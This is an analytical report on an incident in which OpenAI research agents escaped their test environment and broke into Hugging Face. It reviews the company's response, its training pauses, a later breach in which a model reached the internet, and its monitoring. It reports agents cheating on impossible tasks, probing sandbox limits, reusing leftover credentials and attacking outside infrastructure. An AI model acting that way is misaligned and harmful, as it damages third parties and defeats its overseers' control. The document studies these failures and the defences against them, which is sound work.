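Impossible tasks were a large part of the problem. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Yet OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not find a legitimate solution looked for answers elsewhere, and some inferred that Hugging Face might host them.

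Many agents had already obtained a correct answer by cheating. They had read about the test online and concluded that the grading software would also check how they had found the answer, so they continued attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the software had no such check, so continuing the attack did not improve their scores.

Training may have made this behaviour more likely. A training run that contributed to the research model reinforced attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the environment, and these attempts became more common. The model's agents had also trained while the first message board was in use. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The full combination may have been rare and unexpected, but some of its parts are common. Tests often contain tasks that a model cannot do, and cheating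 on tests is a familiar problem.

One simple precaution is to give an agent an acceptable way to give up. For example, a deployer can instruct the purchasing agent to stop and report back if no laptop meets the budget. This will not restrain every model, but it removes one reason to look for a way round the rules.

OpenAI also reports that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. This result, from OpenAI's own test, is some reassurance for customers. It is less reassuring about research inside the company, where OpenAI deliberately runs models without those protections.

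### Three early decisions

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Better monitoring would help only with the warnings that OpenAI missed.

The monitoring worked on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. Responders traced the alert to the right test and found that its agents were using a server in a way nobody had authorised. Given what they knew at the time, the advice to let the test continue was too weak. Stopping it would have delayed some measurements, but agents trained to find security flaws were already acting outside the limits of their task.

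The response on 5 July was much stronger. Taking the server offline and revoking the agents' credentials was proportionate to an administrator-level compromise. Restarting the tests two days later was a mistake. OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about, but the same model was still working on the same impossible tasks, and it found new routes within a day. Gruetzemacher describes this failure, in which people lift containment before removing the cause.

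A team had seen the message board in late May, and so had the responders on 27 June, but its existence and importance were not apparent to OpenAI's leaders when they made that decision during the July response. A single incident record that every later responder has to read before approving a restart would make leaders less likely to miss such information. It would also let the company treat a third alert about one server as more serious than the first.

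After OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym entirely, cut off most of the research environment's internet access and began rebuilding the affected systems. These steps matched the risk but took time to complete. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving that family of models was shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down one more version it had since found. A developer needs a current list of every copy of a model and every place it runs, because compiling one during an incident may take days.

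Organisations need to find leftover files as well as leftover models. On 19 July, agents using a different research model found credentials and tools that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down the agents responsible for an incident is therefore not enough if later agents can use what they left behind.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a weekend, as did the new incident of 20 September. This may be a coincidence, but it meant that whoever was on weekend duty had to make the first decisions. Those employees need the authority to stop a test and the same information as their weekday colleagues.

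### The August pause

OpenAI's pauses after the attack were much wider than its earlier responses, but they did not cover all its work. It first suspended the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Smaller-scale training and testing continued, and OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the pause did not apply to customer products.

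The two reasons to slow down were the attack itself and signs that Astra might reach the Critical cyber level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards rather than just a reaction to the attack. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency to advance". People who feel that urgency will find it hard to decide impartially when a pause should end, so it helps to write down at the start what conditions would end it.

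During the two-week pause, OpenAI strengthened and tested its research environments and extended its monitoring. It said that before the largest run it wanted to validate its safeguards and establish more evidence of alignment. These aims were sensible, and pausing the riskiest work while pursuing them was proportionate to what OpenAI then knew. But "more evidence" does not specify how much is enough, so an outsider could not use it to judge whether the restart on 28 August was justified.

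A measurable condition might require that 1,000 planted attempts to reach the internet all be noticed within 15 minutes. If they were, and the attempts were independent, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar attempts would go unnoticed for longer than that. A more capable model might still make attempts of a kind the test did not include.

### The September incident and its aftermath

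On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

The incident was a partial test of the August measures. Isolation had not improved enough. OpenAI had said it was designing its controls so that compromising one service would not by itself open a way to the internet, but a single configuration error had now opened one. Monitoring had improved a great deal since July, when agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for days before OpenAI's alert and OpenAI took another day to make the connection.

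OpenAI also replayed the July attack with its new monitoring in place. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the real incident, because OpenAI already knew what kind of behaviour the system had to catch. Replaying the monitoring also can't test what people do after an alert, which was the problem on 27 June.

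OpenAI responded to the September incident with a second pause:

| | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI paused | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models |
| How long | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| What it did before restarting | Strengthened and tested its research environments, extended monitoring and gathered evidence of alignment | Cut off internet access, had AI agents try to escape, fixed the flaws they found, and improved monitoring and shutdown |

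The second pause was reasonable, even though the known harm was far smaller than in July. An important safeguard had failed soon after OpenAI strengthened it. If that work had missed one configuration error, it might have missed others, so it made sense to stop more widely for a short time.

The September restart also had better evidence behind it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline training environments and a large-scale effort during the pause to find their weaknesses using OpenAI's own models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, which led to software patches and tighter restrictions.

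In the statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said only that it had not found an easy way to get online that its monitoring would have missed. This is a weaker claim than saying the environment was secure, because there could still be routes that are hard to exploit, or easy ones that the monitoring would detect. A developer could reasonably accept this level of protection if staff can stop a run in time, but it should say how much risk remains.

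OpenAI says it met its conditions for restarting in October, but outsiders had less evidence to judge by. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified its fixes. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* explains that their review covered the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July. The review therefore neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's claims about the October environment. OpenAI could have made the restart more credible by having an outside group repeat some of the escape attempts before 1 October.

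Anthropic responded to its own testing incidents by halting all its cybersecurity tests, including those with outside partners, before it knew the full extent of the problem. It also paused some of its training. This was proportionate, because losing a few days of testing does much less harm than another break-in would. OpenAI's responders, by contrast, had confirmed on 27 June that something was wrong and let the test continue. But Anthropic had an advantage, because OpenAI's disclosure two days before the halt had shown how serious such an incident could be.

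In late September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If that was the reason, the decision matched the risk well, because customers would have given the model access to their own accounts and files, where OpenAI could not control every permission.

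A developer that shelves a release is still at risk from its own model, as the Hugging Face attack had already shown, since the model behind it was unreleased. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, accordingly sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A developer that withholds a model from customers should therefore decide at the same meeting whether its own staff may keep using it, for which tasks and with what access. A customer that was counting on the new version faces a delay, so it should keep its existing agent working until the replacement has arrived and passed a fresh assessment.
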